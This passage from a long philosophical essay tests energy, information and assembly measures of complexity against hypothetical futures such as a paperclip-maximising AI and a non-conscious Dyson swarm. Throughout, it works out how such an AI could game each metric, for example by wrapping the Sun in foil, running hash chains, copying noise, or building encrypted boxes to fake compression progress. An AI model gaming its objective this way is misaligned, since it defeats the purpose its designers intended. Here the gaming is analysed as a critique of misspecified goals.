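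Yudkowsky goes further and says that our standard for moral improvement exists only in human brains. A moral realist, who thinks there are moral truths that any sufficiently thoughtful being might discover, would disagree. But realism doesn't support the energy and complexity measures either, because those truths might be that suffering is bad, or that minds matter equally whatever they are made of.

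Extending moral concern to complexity itself differs from extending it to animals. Campaigners for animals argued that animals suffer as we do, so the reason for caring about people applied to them too. That reason would also cover a conscious machine, but it wouldn't cover a string of digits with great logical depth, so including the string requires a new reason. Environmentalists who value species and ecosystems for their own sake have made a similar move, so it isn't absurd, but calling opponents parochial isn't an argument for it.

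A more serious charge against the strong version of fragility is that it is parochial. Carlsmith takes this up from the economist Robin Hanson, who accuses people worried about AI of treating AIs as outsiders and of wanting too much control over the future. If tiny differences in values ruin everything under heavy optimisation, other people's values should worry us too. Although classical and negative utilitarianism are very similar theories, classical utilitarians want as much bliss as possible, while negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, might prefer an empty universe. Even two hedonists with slightly different definitions of pleasure would want different kinds of hedonium. On this reasoning, someone whose values change a little after reading a moving book becomes a danger to their former self.

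Carlsmith sees that as a reason to doubt the strong premises, and thinks that a great many people would shape the future far better than a paperclip maximiser would. One can agree with him and still reject the test cases. Objecting to a swarm with no experiences requires only that there be somebody for whom things can go well, not that every detail of anyone's values survive. Aliens, animals and machines could meet that condition.

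This view also leaves room for people to misjudge which beings have experiences. Scientists long underestimated what animals feel, and Yudkowsky recalls the science-fiction villains who enslave AIs because they assume that silicon can't be sentient. We can stipulate that a swarm has no experience, but people facing a real one would have to find out, and a preference for minds like our own could easily bias their answer.

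## What the cases score on energy measures

Dividing the Sun's output, 3.83 × 10²⁶ W, by Mercury's mass, 3.3 × 10²³ kg, gives the silent swarm an energy rate density of about 1,160 W/kg, or 1.2 × 10⁷ erg/s/g. This is nearly 80 times Chaisson's figure for the human brain. The swarm scores 2.06 on the Kardashev scale, against 0.73 for humanity today. If only the third of the sunlight that the collectors turn into usable power counts, the swarm still has 26 times the brain's energy rate density and a Kardashev score of 2.01.

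The swarm's energy rate density isn't unusual for a machine. *Energy Flows in Low-Entropy Complex Systems* gives a range of 10 to 3,000 W/kg for machines. A three-kilowatt electric kettle that weighs 2 kg with its water has 1,500 W/kg while it heats up, which is higher than the swarm's value.

### Paperclips and stored results

The finished stack of paperclips scores almost zero. Chaisson gives a crystalline rock a value of about zero and a black dwarf, the cold remnant of a star, a value of zero. If the AI packed a mass of paperclips equal to Mercury's into a ball the size of the planet and left it in the same orbit, about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W of sunlight would fall on it, or 0.005 erg/s/g.

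That result depends on the clips staying packed together. A one-gram clip contains about 16 cm of steel wire 1 mm thick, and it could catch about 1.5 W if it floated alone at Mercury's distance from the Sun. The AI's 3 × 10²⁶ clips contain enough wire to block most of the Sun's light. Allowing for gaps and reflection, a loose cloud of them might score about a third as much as the swarm, or more than twenty times as much as a brain.

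Chaisson's figure for the Earth's lower atmosphere and upper ocean, 75 erg/s/g, includes all the sunlight they absorb, much of which only warms the surface. By the same accounting, sunlight that only warms a paperclip would count too, even if it does no work.

The machinery that makes the clips has a high score while it is running. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes at least 1.8 × 10³⁰ J. If most of that work happens in four years, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, it takes about 1.4 × 10²² W. Machinery with a thousandth of the planet's mass would then use about 430,000 erg/s/g, three times the brain's value and close to Chaisson's value for human society. When the last machine turns itself into clips, energy use per gram falls to almost zero. If energy use measured progress, the conversion would count as an advance and its completion as a collapse, although the AI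 has produced nothing anyone wants at either stage.

Likewise, in the useless computation case, the computers score like any others while they calculate, but the diamond that holds the results scores zero because it needs no power.

The paperclips score zero on Chaisson's measure, but so does a painting, as Vidal and Delahaye point out. They also mention Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Its patterns can become very intricate, but energy plays no part in the rules. Chaisson could reply that he is measuring only systems that a flow of energy keeps going. That is a reasonable restriction, but it means that a score of zero is not evidence about the worth of the paperclips or the painting.

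### Flames, storms and bacteria

The Sun's value of 2 erg/s/g is the lowest among the natural dissipators. Rainfall gives an estimate of a hurricane's value. If a storm drops an average of 1.5 cm of rain a day over its area, the condensing water vapour releases about 430 W above each square metre. That heat is spread through about 10,000 kg of air, so the storm's value is around 400 erg/s/g, a little under half that of the average plant. The winds carry well under 1% of that energy, so counting only the energy of motion would bring the hurricane down to roughly the Sun's level.

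The hurricane scores higher on the Kardashev scale. A storm 1,000 km across would release about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ W, nearly twenty times what humanity uses, and would score 0.85. The Sun alone would score 2.06, the same as the swarm. Nobody ranks storms or stars this way because the scale is for civilisations, but the formula doesn't test for that, so people have to decide whether something is a civilisation before applying it.

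A candle flame scores highest. The candle burns about 6 g of wax an hour, which releases around 75 W. The glowing gas fills about a cubic centimetre and weighs only about a quarter of a milligram because it is so hot. That gives roughly 3 × 10¹² erg/s/g, about 20 million times the brain's value.

For bacteria, the figures come from Chaisson himself. Solis (2023), in *Reexamining “Free Energy Rate Density” as a Complexity Metric*, collected the awkward cases in Chaisson's 2001 book:

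| System | erg/s/g | Multiple of the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Pentium II computer chip | 10¹¹ | about 700,000 |
| *Azotobacter*, a soil bacterium | 10⁷ | about 70 |
| *E. coli* | 10⁶ | about 7 |
| Person riding a bicycle | 10⁵ | 0.7 |
| *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism | 10⁴ | 0.07 |
| Average plant | 900 | 0.006 |

The three other wild organisms all score higher than the plant, and the simpler they are, the higher they score. The soil bacterium's score almost matches the silent swarm's. Chaisson says that bacteria in poor environments may have only about 1 erg/s/g, less than the Sun. Bacteria therefore span seven powers of ten, while the Sun and the brain are only five apart. A well-fed cell does differ from a starving one, but it is hardly ten million times as intricate.

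Solis reports several explanations that Chaisson offers for bacteria's high scores. *Azotobacter* can shut down when food is scarce, small organisms have a lot of surface for their volume, and a single cell has to perform all of life's functions. The first is a reason to average energy use over time. To come down to the brain's level, *Azotobacter* would have to be active for only about five and a half days a year, and to match the average plant, only about 47 minutes. Solis replies that *E. coli* and paramecia don't form spores, and that many plants are also dormant for long periods. The other two explanations are probably right about why bacteria use so much energy, but they trace it to size, which is no reason to think a higher score means greater complexity.

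### Recomputing the chip

The Pentium II is the most extreme entry in the table, and its figure is hard to reproduce. A late version used about 27 W, and its die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, measured about 130 mm². At a thickness of 0.7 mm, the die would weigh about 0.2 g, so its energy rate density was about 1.3 × 10⁹ erg/s/g. Chaisson's book gives 10¹¹, roughly a hundred times more. Getting that value would require counting only about the top 9 micrometres of the silicon, where the transistors and wiring are.

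Nvidia's B200, a recent AI accelerator, draws about 1,000 W and has two dies of about 800 mm² each. Together the dies weigh about 3 g, so the same calculation gives 3.5 × 10⁹ erg/s/g, about 23,000 times the brain's value. (Some of the power goes to memory chips, so the true figure for the dies is a little lower.) The B200 can do more than a hundred thousand times as many calculations per second as the Pentium II, but its value on this measure is less than three times as high.

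Vidal and Delahaye object that energy measures miss this kind of improvement. They cite a finding that the number of calculations per unit of energy has doubled about every year and a half since the 1960s.

Even at the lower figure, the Pentium II far outscores a brain. Solis finds it strange to call such chips more complex than brains, partly because Chaisson, in his 2001 book, also calls the brain the most exquisite clump of matter in the known universe. Solis adds that brains have around 100 trillion connections between neurons and do much besides calculate.

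### Where the system ends

Most people don't use a bare die. They use a computer, and Chaisson gives a desktop machine from around 1990 as 250 W and 13 kg, which is about 200,000 erg/s/g. So the processor loses nearly all its lead over the brain once the case, power supply and disk drive count as part of the system. This happens to almost everything on the list:

| System | Smaller boundary | erg/s/g | Larger boundary | erg/s/g |
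|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candle | Glowing gas | 3 × 10¹² | Gas and 50 g of wax | 1.5 × 10⁷ |
| Silent swarm | Processors like the B200 | 3.5 × 10⁹ | Whole solar system | 2 |
| Home computer | Processor die | about 10⁹ | Desktop machine | 200,000 |
| Humanity | Human bodies | 500,000 | Everything people have made | 160 |
| Sunlit Earth | Lower air and upper ocean | 75 | Whole planet | 0.0002 |

The solar system's energy rate density is 2 erg/s/g before the AI arrives and still 2 after the AI has taken Mercury apart to build the swarm. The Sun has more than 99.8% of the system's mass and produces nearly all its power, and the swarm changes neither the Sun's mass nor its output. The swarm intercepts the light and gives it off again as heat.

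For humanity, the larger boundary includes the buildings, roads, machines and other things people have made and still use. In *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (2020), Emily Elhacham and colleagues estimated the mass of these things at about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg, some 3,000 times the mass of human bodies. Dividing 18 terawatts by that gives about 160 erg/s/g, less than a fifth of the average plant's value. Hunter-gatherers, who had hardly any possessions, would stay near 40,000, so industrial society would count as a large step backwards on this boundary.

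Chaisson defends counting only bodies by arguing that nobody includes clothes when weighing a person, the body when measuring the brain, or the galaxy when measuring the Sun. He also compares society to an ant colony, whose essence is the ants, not the dirt and tunnels around them.

The comparison with clothes fails because clothes don't use power. Chaisson gives average energy use as about 2.6 kW per person, of which the body uses only about 130 W. The other 95% powers cars, furnaces, factories and computers. He counts that energy but leaves out the mass of that equipment. An ant colony's score doesn't have this problem because the colony has no such equipment.

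His treatment of the Earth suggests a better rule, which is to count only the mass that energy flows through. He leaves out the planet's interior because sunlight doesn't flow through it. By the same rule, a power station belongs in society's mass, and so do most of the machines it supplies. But he doesn't follow this rule for the Milky Way, where he includes dark matter even though it gives off no light. This lowers the galaxy's figure from 0.3 to 0.1.

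Applied to the swarm, the rule would count the collectors and computers but not the Sun, which gives the swarm 1,160 W/kg. That seems the fairest choice, but an AI could raise its score by building the same computers with thinner mirrors. Solis notes that many systems have no clear edge. Fish and plankton drift in and out of a coral reef, and it is hard to say where any economy smaller than the world's ends.

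### Waste and circularity

Chaisson's definition counts only free energy, but Solis points out that Chaisson admits in the 2001 book to using total energy instead. *Energy Flows in Low-Entropy Complex Systems* has the same mismatch because it calculates the Sun's value from its total light output.

Waste therefore raises the score. Two refrigerators might keep food equally cold, but the one with worse insulation uses more electricity and so looks more complex. Chaisson himself estimates that society wastes about two thirds of the energy it uses. Excluding that waste would lower society's value from 500,000 to about 170,000 erg/s/g, barely above the brain's 150,000, though the brain's value would also need correcting for waste.

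Nobody knows how to make that correction in general. Solis asks how much of a large city's energy maintains its structures and moves its people, and how much is waste. He cites estimates that the extra energy for thinking hard is between almost nothing and about 5% of the brain's total. Chaisson could fairly answer that the rest isn't wasted, since it keeps the cells alive. But that answer depends on a view about what the brain's energy is for, and he wanted a number he could simply measure.

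Solis's other main objection is that nobody has checked energy rate density against anything independent. Solis, a physician, compares it to a new blood test for heart attacks. If the new test is the only evidence that a patient had a heart attack, it will appear perfect. Complexity has no agreed standard test, so Solis would compare energy rate density with several other measures and criteria. The physicist Seth Lloyd, who has listed more than forty complexity measures, told Solis he hadn't come across energy rate density.

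Galaxies show how the reasoning can become circular. The Milky Way scores lower than the Sun, and Chaisson concludes that galaxies are simpler than stars. Solis finds this odd, because a galaxy contains stars as well as planets, nebulae and black holes, and wholes are usually more complex than their parts. Chaisson says he once thought so too, and had compared the galaxy in print to the life in a tide pool or a tropical forest, but he changed his mind. He gives reasons besides the low score, such as that collisions between galaxies leave a mess, much as train crashes do. But if a low score can persuade people that something is simple, then finding that simple things score low is poor evidence for the measure.

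Human activities are a clearer test, because people already have some idea of which ones are complicated. Chaisson gives leisurely fishing about 30,000 erg/s/g, cutting a tree 80,000 and cycling 200,000, and says these figures rise with the complexity of the task. Solis answers that cyclists use most of their energy to move their legs and very little to balance. Sewing by hand needs years of practice and precise control of small muscles. But the sources he found put it at only 65 to 125 kcal an hour, several times less than swinging an axe, so the score here seems to track effort.

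Solis suspects that the measure broadly agrees with the main stages of cosmic history, and that with enough samples the averages might rise from stars to bacteria to multicellular life. His data don't yet show the rise from bacteria to multicellular life.

### Averages and optimal ranges

Chaisson acknowledges the exceptions in *Energy Flows in Low-Entropy Complex Systems*, where he says that the overall trend matters more than precise values and that a realistic chart should have outliers because evolution needs variation to work on. He also warns in his 2014 review against comparing one animal at rest with another at full exertion. A horse uses about 8,000 erg/s/g standing still and 500,000 when running as hard as it can, and growing bacteria are more like the running horse.

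This helps only partly with the bacteria, because a top cyclist can briefly reach about 500,000 erg/s/g, which is still only half the figure for *E. coli*. It also leaves Chaisson with the modest claim that categories of things tend to score higher the later they appeared. That may be enough for historians, but someone deciding which particular future to build needs a measure that works on single cases.

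Averaging over time doesn't lower the swarm's score either, because the swarm doesn't sleep or go dormant and the Sun will shine steadily for billions of years. Its score is well within the range Chaisson gives for machines and close to his figure for a commercial airliner, about 10⁷ erg/s/g. On his chart, the swarm would extend the upward curve.

The remaining test is Chaisson's optimal range, above which a system destroys itself. A sheet at Mercury's distance from the Sun that absorbed all the sunlight falling on it and gave off heat from both sides would settle at about 260°C. That is too hot for ordinary electronics, but the computers could sit in the shade behind the mirrors, so the swarm needn't destroy itself.

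The range also doesn't seem to be a limit on energy per gram. A candle flame lasts for hours at a value hundreds of thousands of times the swarm's. Whether something overheats depends on how quickly it can shed heat, which depends more on its surface area and surroundings than on its mass. In any case, Chaisson took the ranges from existing systems, so they could only show that the swarm resembles other machines. He can accept that, but it is a much bigger problem for anyone who wants the score to rise.

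### Whether energy can be gamed

Verdon does want a score to go up, and he says that energy "cannot be gamed". Power readings are hard to fake, but someone first has to decide which energy to count. If humanity counted the sunlight falling on its cropland as energy it uses, which one could argue for because people cleared and planted the land, its Kardashev score would rise from 0.73 to about 0.95 without anyone building anything.

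The AI could also copy the government with the desert heaters on a far larger scale, by skipping the computers and wrapping the Sun in black-painted kitchen foil at Mercury's distance. This would take about half a percent of Mercury's mass. The foil would absorb all the sunlight and release it as heat, so accurate measurements would give it a Kardashev score of 2.06, the same as the swarm's, and an energy rate density of about 2 × 10⁹ erg/s/g, around 180 times the swarm's.

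Verdon's fuller definition counts only energy that sustains a civilisation and helps it grow, so it excludes the foil as it excluded the heaters. But applying it requires working out which part of the energy flow does that, and Solis found a similar question hard to answer even for a city. Verdon's claim needs a quantity that is both easy to measure and harder to game, but each of his definitions has only one of these properties.

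Like the self-repairing paperclip factories, the silent swarm would meet the fuller definition, unless Verdon denied that it was a civilisation. The AI can use some of its power to repair old collectors and build new ones, so it would qualify without gaming the definition.

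## What the cases score on information measures

Information measures score how a thing is arranged, whereas energy measures score a painting and a diamond full of stored results at zero. But someone first has to encode the thing as a string of symbols, and the scores depend heavily on the encoding. Deacon and Koutroufinis (2012), in *Information, complexity, and dynamic depth*, object that such measures describe the encoding rather than the thing itself and leave out what the symbols mean.

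### Noise and the level of detail

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a string, gives the inert tiling a very low score. The program needs to describe only one clip, the spacing and the number of clips, which takes 89 bits. Even if the clip took 10,000 bits to describe, the score would be less than two millionths of the 6.4 billion bits in a plain listing of the human genome. The useless computation also scores low. A program of a few thousand bits could produce all 5 × 10²² binary digits of π that a gram of Armstrong and Sandberg's diamond could hold. The same gram filled with the results of coin tosses would score about 5 × 10²².

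The AI could raise the tiling's score by bending each clip at random. If recording each clip's bends took 100 bits, the tiling would score about 3 × 10²⁸ bits.

The score also rises if the description goes down to individual atoms. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, point out that the Kolmogorov complexity of a random sample is close to the entropy of the distribution it was drawn from. The entropy of iron at room temperature is about five bits per atom, so an exact snapshot of a one-gram clip would take around 5 × 10²² bits, nearly all of them recording how its atoms were vibrating. A hot clip would score higher than a cold one, and 1.3 litres of water would score roughly as high as a brain.

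Nobody in this debate wants to maximise that number. Aaronson and colleagues say a complexity measure should be low for both simple and random objects, and high only for interesting objects that are neither.

### Coffee and cream

Aaronson and colleagues test a measure they call apparent complexity, which is meant to behave that way. They smooth an object to remove its random detail, then measure the Kolmogorov complexity of what remains. For a photograph, this could mean blurring it and seeing how well the blurred version compresses.

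The researchers tested the approach on a simulated cup of coffee, a square grid of cells with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. At each step, the program swaps a neighbouring pair of unlike particles, so the two liquids gradually mix. To estimate entropy, the researchers compressed the whole grid with the file-compression program gzip and recorded the file size. To estimate complexity, they replaced each cell with the average of the cells around it, sorted the averages into mostly coffee, mostly cream and mixed, and compressed that simpler picture.

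Entropy rose as the coffee and cream mixed, while complexity rose and then fell. The smoothed picture starts as two plain layers and ends as an even brown. In between, it has tendrils of cream, which take more bits to describe. Peak complexity grew in proportion to the cup's width. The researchers think the universe follows the same pattern, from a smooth hot plasma, through stars and planets, to an almost empty future about 10¹⁰⁰ years from now.

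The method gave a misleading result in a second version of the simulation, where the cream particles ignore one another and any number can share a cell. Complexity again seemed to rise and fall, but the researchers suspected the step that sorted cells into categories. A cell whose average lay near the line between two categories could fall on either side by chance, which made the compressed file longer. They switched to seven categories and allowed a cell to move by one category to match most of its row. The rise then disappeared in the second version but remained in the first. They also proved that the second version never becomes complex, because a formula can predict its smoothed picture from little more than the grid size and the time elapsed. They have not proved that the first version does become complex, because a compressed file gives only an upper limit on Kolmogorov complexity.

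Apparent complexity gives most of the test cases the low scores people would expect. When smoothed, a stack of clips becomes a repeating pattern or plain grey, and averaging removes any random bends. A diamond full of digits becomes an even grey, and a swarm of identical computers becomes a regular haze. A hurricane scores higher because it has an eye and spiral bands.

But the diamond would smooth to the same grey if it held every book ever written. The measure gives useless results a low score because their detail is fine, not because they are useless. A finer smoothing that kept the letters of the books would also keep the digits. Aaronson and colleagues admit that the choice of smoothing could reflect the investigator's prejudices. They defend averaging over nearby cells on the grounds that large features are easier to observe than small ones, but they would prefer a measure that didn't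 rely on human perception.

They discuss two alternatives that need no smoothing. One, sophistication, is roughly the length of the part of an object's shortest description that records its regularities rather than its random details. But they show that the output of a short program that uses some randomness almost certainly has low sophistication, so they conclude that sophistication never becomes large for physical systems like the coffee. If simple laws and a simple beginning produced the universe, people would seem to have low sophistication too.

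The other alternative, light-cone complexity, measures how much information each point's past contains about its future. Aaronson and colleagues note that a well-mixed cup that hardly changes would score highly, because its random pattern stays the same. An undisturbed stack of randomly bent clips would also score highly.

### Copies of deep things

Logical depth is the number of steps a shortest or nearly shortest program takes to print an object. The tiling scores low on this measure if a clip is just a bent piece of wire. A program needs at least one step for each bit it prints, so a planet of clips has a high step count because of its size. Beyond the steps needed for printing, drawing one clip and repeating it takes hardly any computation. The tiling is therefore shallow under Vidal and Delahaye's global rule, which measures the depth of everything together.

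But a steel paperclip may be nearly as deep as the civilisation behind it, as Bennett thought a ring pull was, because the clip is evidence of the AI and of the people who built the AI. Vidal and Delahaye leave open where an object's history should begin, and ask whether a person's should start at their birth, the origin of life or the origin of the universe. If the history goes back far enough, the paperclips get a good deal of depth from the civilisation they replaced.

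The additive rule then multiplies that depth by 3 × 10²⁶, the number of clips. Suppose the AI instead replaced everything in reach with copies of the deepest object it could make. The additive total and the product would be as high as possible. So would the egalitarian score, which is the depth of the shallowest component, because every component would be equally deep. The elitist rule counts only the deepest component, so the rest would not affect the score. Only the global rule would give a higher score for making different deep things.

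### Digits of π and hash chains

The global rule still rewards the useless computation if its results are deep. Vidal and Delahaye count the digits of π as deep, but their depth depends on which program's running time one measures. The series 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + ⋯, which adds up to π/4, makes a very short program but needs about ten billion terms to get ten digits right. With this method, the AI would never reach the hundredth digit. Much faster formulas let a desktop computer calculate a billion digits within minutes, and a program using one of them might be a few thousand bits longer.

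If only the shortest program counts, the digits may be extremely deep just because that program is slow. If programs a few thousand bits longer also count, the digits are shallow, because computing them takes little longer than printing them. Bennett's definition allows for both results, since the digits could be deep at 20 bits of confidence and shallow at 10,000.

A hash chain is harder to shorten. A hash function scrambles any input into an output of fixed length, 256 bits for the function Bitcoin uses. To make a chain, the AI feeds each output back in as the next input. Nobody knows a shortcut to the millionth output, although nobody has proved that none exists. A fast chip might do ten million steps a second, or about 3 × 10¹⁴ in a year.

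If the AI stores only the last output, its year of work produces nothing deep. The output is 256 bits long, and a program that prints those bits directly is shorter than one that contains the hash function. In general, shorter results have less room for depth because they are easier to print directly.

The AI can get around this by storing an output roughly every nine hours. By the end of the year it has 1,000 outputs totaling 256,000 bits, about as much as 5,000 words of text, while a program that runs the chain needs only a few thousand bits. Another program could save nine hours for each output it prints directly, but each one makes the program 256 bits longer, so cutting the year in half would add 128,000 bits. The file is therefore about a year deep at any reasonable level of confidence, if the chain has no shortcut.

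The AI can also start a second chain from a different input. The global rule discounts copies, but these chains aren't copies, so a program that prints both has to do both years of work. With enough chips, the AI could run millions of chains at once and fill its diamond with results that nobody wants, and each chain would add the same amount to the total.

Aaronson and colleagues raise the opposite problem, that interesting things need not be deep. They are uneasy about using running time as a stand-in for complexity because short, fast programs can produce intricate patterns, including the tendrils of cream in their coffee cup.

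### Weighing a memory against the biosphere

Taken strictly, Vidal and Delahaye's imperative to preserve organized complexity would forbid an AI from destroying the biosphere, however many hash chains it ran. But in discussing a murderer, they say that preserving is sometimes less important than augmenting or promoting, and they don't say how much of either would outweigh a given loss.

If the imperatives do trade off against each other, the memory could soon outweigh the biosphere. Plants take in about 10¹⁴ W of sunlight, and the swarm would intercept nearly four trillion times as much. In about nine hours it would collect as much energy as plants would capture in 3.8 billion years at their present rate. Even if its computers did a million times less computation per joule than living things do, it would match all the computation in the history of life in about a thousand years. Any exchange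 rate that Vidal and Delahaye chose would only delay the point at which the memory outweighed the biosphere.

The AI could also record a good deal of information about living things before destroying them. The genomes of ten million species, at a billion base pairs each, would fill less than a microgram of the diamond. A record of 10¹⁸ bits for each of eight billion people would fit in about 160 kg. Nobody would be alive, but Vidal and Delahaye count backing up data as a form of preservation.

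They could answer that the right action preserves and increases complexity at every level, from individuals to the planet, so gains in one place can't excuse losses in another. They also argue that keeping things we don't need yet can help to create more later. These are reasons for caution, but the first requires treating living people and ecosystems as levels that must not get worse, and depth alone gives no reason to prefer a living forest to a deeper record of it. The second no longer applies once the AI has a complete record.

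Deacon and Koutroufinis look for the difference in how a thing works. Their own measure, dynamical depth, counts nested levels of organisation. Machines have little of it, self-organising systems such as a hurricane have more, and living and thinking systems have the most. This puts the swarm below a bacterium, which many people would accept. But it also puts bacteria and people in the same broad category, and a swarm that repaired and reproduced itself might qualify as living. (They say that logical depth ranks random strings highest, but that is true of Kolmogorov complexity, not of depth.)

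### Assembly theory

Sara Walker and the chemist Lee Cronin developed assembly theory mainly to detect life. An object's assembly index is the smallest number of joins needed to build it from basic parts, when the builder can reuse anything already built. The string ABABABAB takes three joins, because the first joins A and B, the second joins two copies of AB, and the third joins two copies of ABAB. A string of eight different letters takes seven joins.

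Sharma, Czégel and colleagues (2023), in *Assembly theory explains and quantifies selection and evolution*, combine the index with the number of copies:

A = Σ e^(aᵢ) × (nᵢ − 1) / N_T

Here aᵢ is the assembly index of the i-th kind of object, nᵢ is its number of copies, and N_T is the total number of objects. They describe A as the amount of selection needed to produce the collection. A very complicated molecule might form once by chance, but is very unlikely to form twice. If a sample consists of 1,000 copies of one object with an index of 15, A is e¹⁵ × 999/1,000, or about 3.3 million. If it consists of 1,000 different objects with that index, A is zero because every nᵢ − 1 is zero.

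The number 15 comes from experiments with a mass spectrometer. Walker (2026), in *Metrology of Complexity*, reports that of the samples tested, only those made by living things contained molecules with an index above about 15. The amino acid tryptophan has an index of 12, and ATP, which carries energy in cells, has 21.

The Sun, a flame and a hurricane score low on this measure because they consist mostly of atoms and small molecules. A bacterium scores very high because it contains many copies of large proteins. The measure handles the natural dissipators much better than energy rate density does.

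A thousand different paintings score zero, and so do a thousand people, if each person counts as one object. Defenders can reply that people contain many copies of the same molecules and cells, which would score high at that level. But an AI that wanted the largest possible A would still have a reason to remove variety. A collection of 500 copies of an object with an index of 15 and 500 copies of another with an index of 10 scores about 1.6 million. Replacing the simpler objects with copies of the complex one doubles the score. Since A is an average over all the objects, it is highest when they are all copies of the most complex one.

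The score for a planet of paperclips depends heavily on the choice of parts. A clip made of 160 identical millimetre lengths of wire takes eight joins, ignoring its bends, so the planet scores about 3,000. Building each clip from atoms takes at least 74 joins, which raises the score to at least 10³². Assembly theorists haven't settled how to count copies in solids such as minerals. Walker thinks the scale at which the material's structure repeats should determine the answer.

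The useless results score zero if the AI keeps one copy, but a second copy raises the score enormously. A million digits of π contain few long repeats, so their index would be in the tens of thousands. A million coin tosses would have about the same index, so two copies of a file of noise would score about as highly as two copies of a file of π.

Sharma and colleagues say they want only to detect that some process favoured making these objects. They don't claim that a high score is good, and they say they don't model the functional differences that selection might act on. On that reading, the silent swarm should score very highly, because a planet's worth of identical computers is excellent evidence that something was selecting for computers. *The Physics of Causation* (2026) keeps the same two ingredients in a newer equation with an added constant, and describes A as the selection needed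 both to generate and to maintain the objects.

Critics doubt even the claim about detection. Jaeger (2024), in *Assembly Theory*, argues that the measure shows only that something has skewed the outcome, which need not be natural selection. He mentions hurricanes and candle flames, which can form complex and improbable structures, and energy barriers that speed up some reactions and slow others. He still thinks the theory is worth considering as a way to notice that something unexpected is happening. *Which Structures Carry Information?* (2024) adds that a high score can be evidence of selection without identifying which structures stored or copied the information.

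*Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression* (Abrahão, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues, 2024) argues that the assembly index is a version of the methods behind ZIP files, which also save space by reusing repeated blocks. It says that existing compression programs separate living from non-living samples at least as well, and cites work finding that crystals formed without life can exceed the threshold. *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy* (2024) makes a similar case for simple statistical measures.

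Proponents reply that the index rests on physical operations, such as forming a chemical bond, and that laboratories can measure it without knowing a molecule's structure. *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity* defends assembly as a new kind of complexity that researchers can measure directly. However, Siebert, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Assembly Spaces*, now estimate the index with algorithms for formal grammars, which at least shows that assembly theory and formal grammars are closely related. If the critics are right, it is easier to see why copied noise scores so well, because compression handles noise worst.

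### Functional information

Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, propose that a system's functional information increases over time when something selects for a function. The formula is

I = −log₂ F

where F is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform the function at least as well as a chosen level. If one setting of eight switches out of 256 opens a lock, that setting has 8 bits of functional information. If every setting opens it, the figure is zero.

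A paperclip factory scores highly if the chosen function is making paperclips, but zero if it is teaching children to read. Suppose that only one in 10³⁰⁰ arrangements of the factory's parts would make a million clips a day, which gives it about 997 bits for making paperclips. If the AI improves the factory until only one arrangement in 10³¹⁰ does as well, the figure rises to about 1,030. The proposed law would hold in the paperclip universe, with the AI doing the selecting.

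*Function, Complexity and Thermodynamics in Adaptive and Intelligent Soft Matter Systems* (2026) states that the material and its use together define the function, and that an external user chooses that function. In the test cases, that user is the AI. The results stored in the diamond score highly for being exactly those results, and the swarm scores highly for calculating.

Wong and colleagues name three basic grounds on which nature selects, none of which needs a user: lasting unchanged, lasting by staying active, and generating novelty. The finished stack of clips lasts very well, but so would a plain lump of iron, and the score is low when most arrangements would last too. An AI does better on the other two grounds, because a swarm that repairs itself stays active and an AI that keeps finding new alloys for its clips generates novelty.

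Hazen concedes that nobody can calculate F for most objects. *Metabolism, information, and viability in a simulated physically-plausible protocell* (2024) notes that a rigorous calculation requires knowing every possible configuration and how well each performs. Its estimate covers only 160 strands, so the result cannot exceed 7.3 bits. Walker objects that researchers must already know the function, and that the space of possibilities is usually too large to count. There may be 10⁶⁰ possible molecules made from up to 30 atoms of four common elements. The factory figures above would be even harder to check.

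The biologist Meredith Root-Bernstein criticised the law in 2024 on other grounds, including that simple organisms remain extremely common and that the theory puts humans at the centre. Wong, Bartlett and colleagues replied in *Reply to Root-Bernstein* (2024) that most of the universe is still in a low-complexity state, and that they never claimed "any objective moral value" for more functional information. They can therefore accept all of these scores. Someone who wanted to use the measure as a goal would first have to choose the functions, and that choice would settle most of the moral question.

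### Compression progress

In a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed giving an AI the goal of maximising compression progress, which it makes when it learns to describe its observations more briefly. Someone who discovers the law of gravity, for example, can replace long tables of planetary positions with an equation and a few starting values. Schmidhuber expected this goal to lead an AI towards science and art, since both involve finding hidden regularities.

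Yudkowsky objected that the AI could get the reward more easily by building boxes that encrypt a very regular stream of data with a secret key and later reveal the key. Suppose a box outputs a million encrypted zeros. Without the key, they look like coin tosses, and the AI needs about a million bits to store them. With a 256-bit key, it needs only the key and a short program. It has made almost a million bits of progress without learning anything about the world, and it can repeat this with another box.

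Compression progress is harder to satisfy than most of the other measures because it depends on what an observer learns, so a stack of clips doesn't score. But the observer need not be conscious or care about what it finds. The encrypted zeros had low Kolmogorov complexity from the start, and the AI made progress only because it had been unable to find the key. Science is often similar, since a simple law exists before anyone discovers it. To count the astronomer's progress but not that of the owner of the boxes, Schmidhuber would need to say which discoveries are worth making.

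The table lists the scores. It leaves out the human brain as a baseline because nobody can calculate most of these measures for a brain.

| Measure | Inert tiling | Useless computation | Silent swarm | Natural dissipators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | Low, unless the clips vary at random | Low | Low, unless its memories hold noise | High if described atom by atom |
| Apparent complexity | Low | Low | Low | Higher for a hurricane |
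| Logical depth, global rule | Low for a bent wire, higher if it counts as evidence of its makers | High if the results have no shortcut | Depends on what it has stored | High for a bacterium, probably low for the others |
| Logical depth, additive rule | The depth of one clip times 3 × 10²⁶ | High, and copies add more | High if each computer holds deep results | Very high for many bacteria |
| Dynamical depth | Low | Low | Low | Medium for a hurricane, high for a bacterium |
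| Assembly | About 3,000 to at least 10³², depending on the parts | Zero for one copy, enormous for two | Very high | High for a bacterium, low for the others |
| Functional information | Low for lasting, higher for holding paper | High for storing those exact results | High for calculating | Depends on the function |
| Compression progress | None | None, since the AI already has the program | High if it builds the boxes | None |

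## Whether physics or competition favours conscious minds

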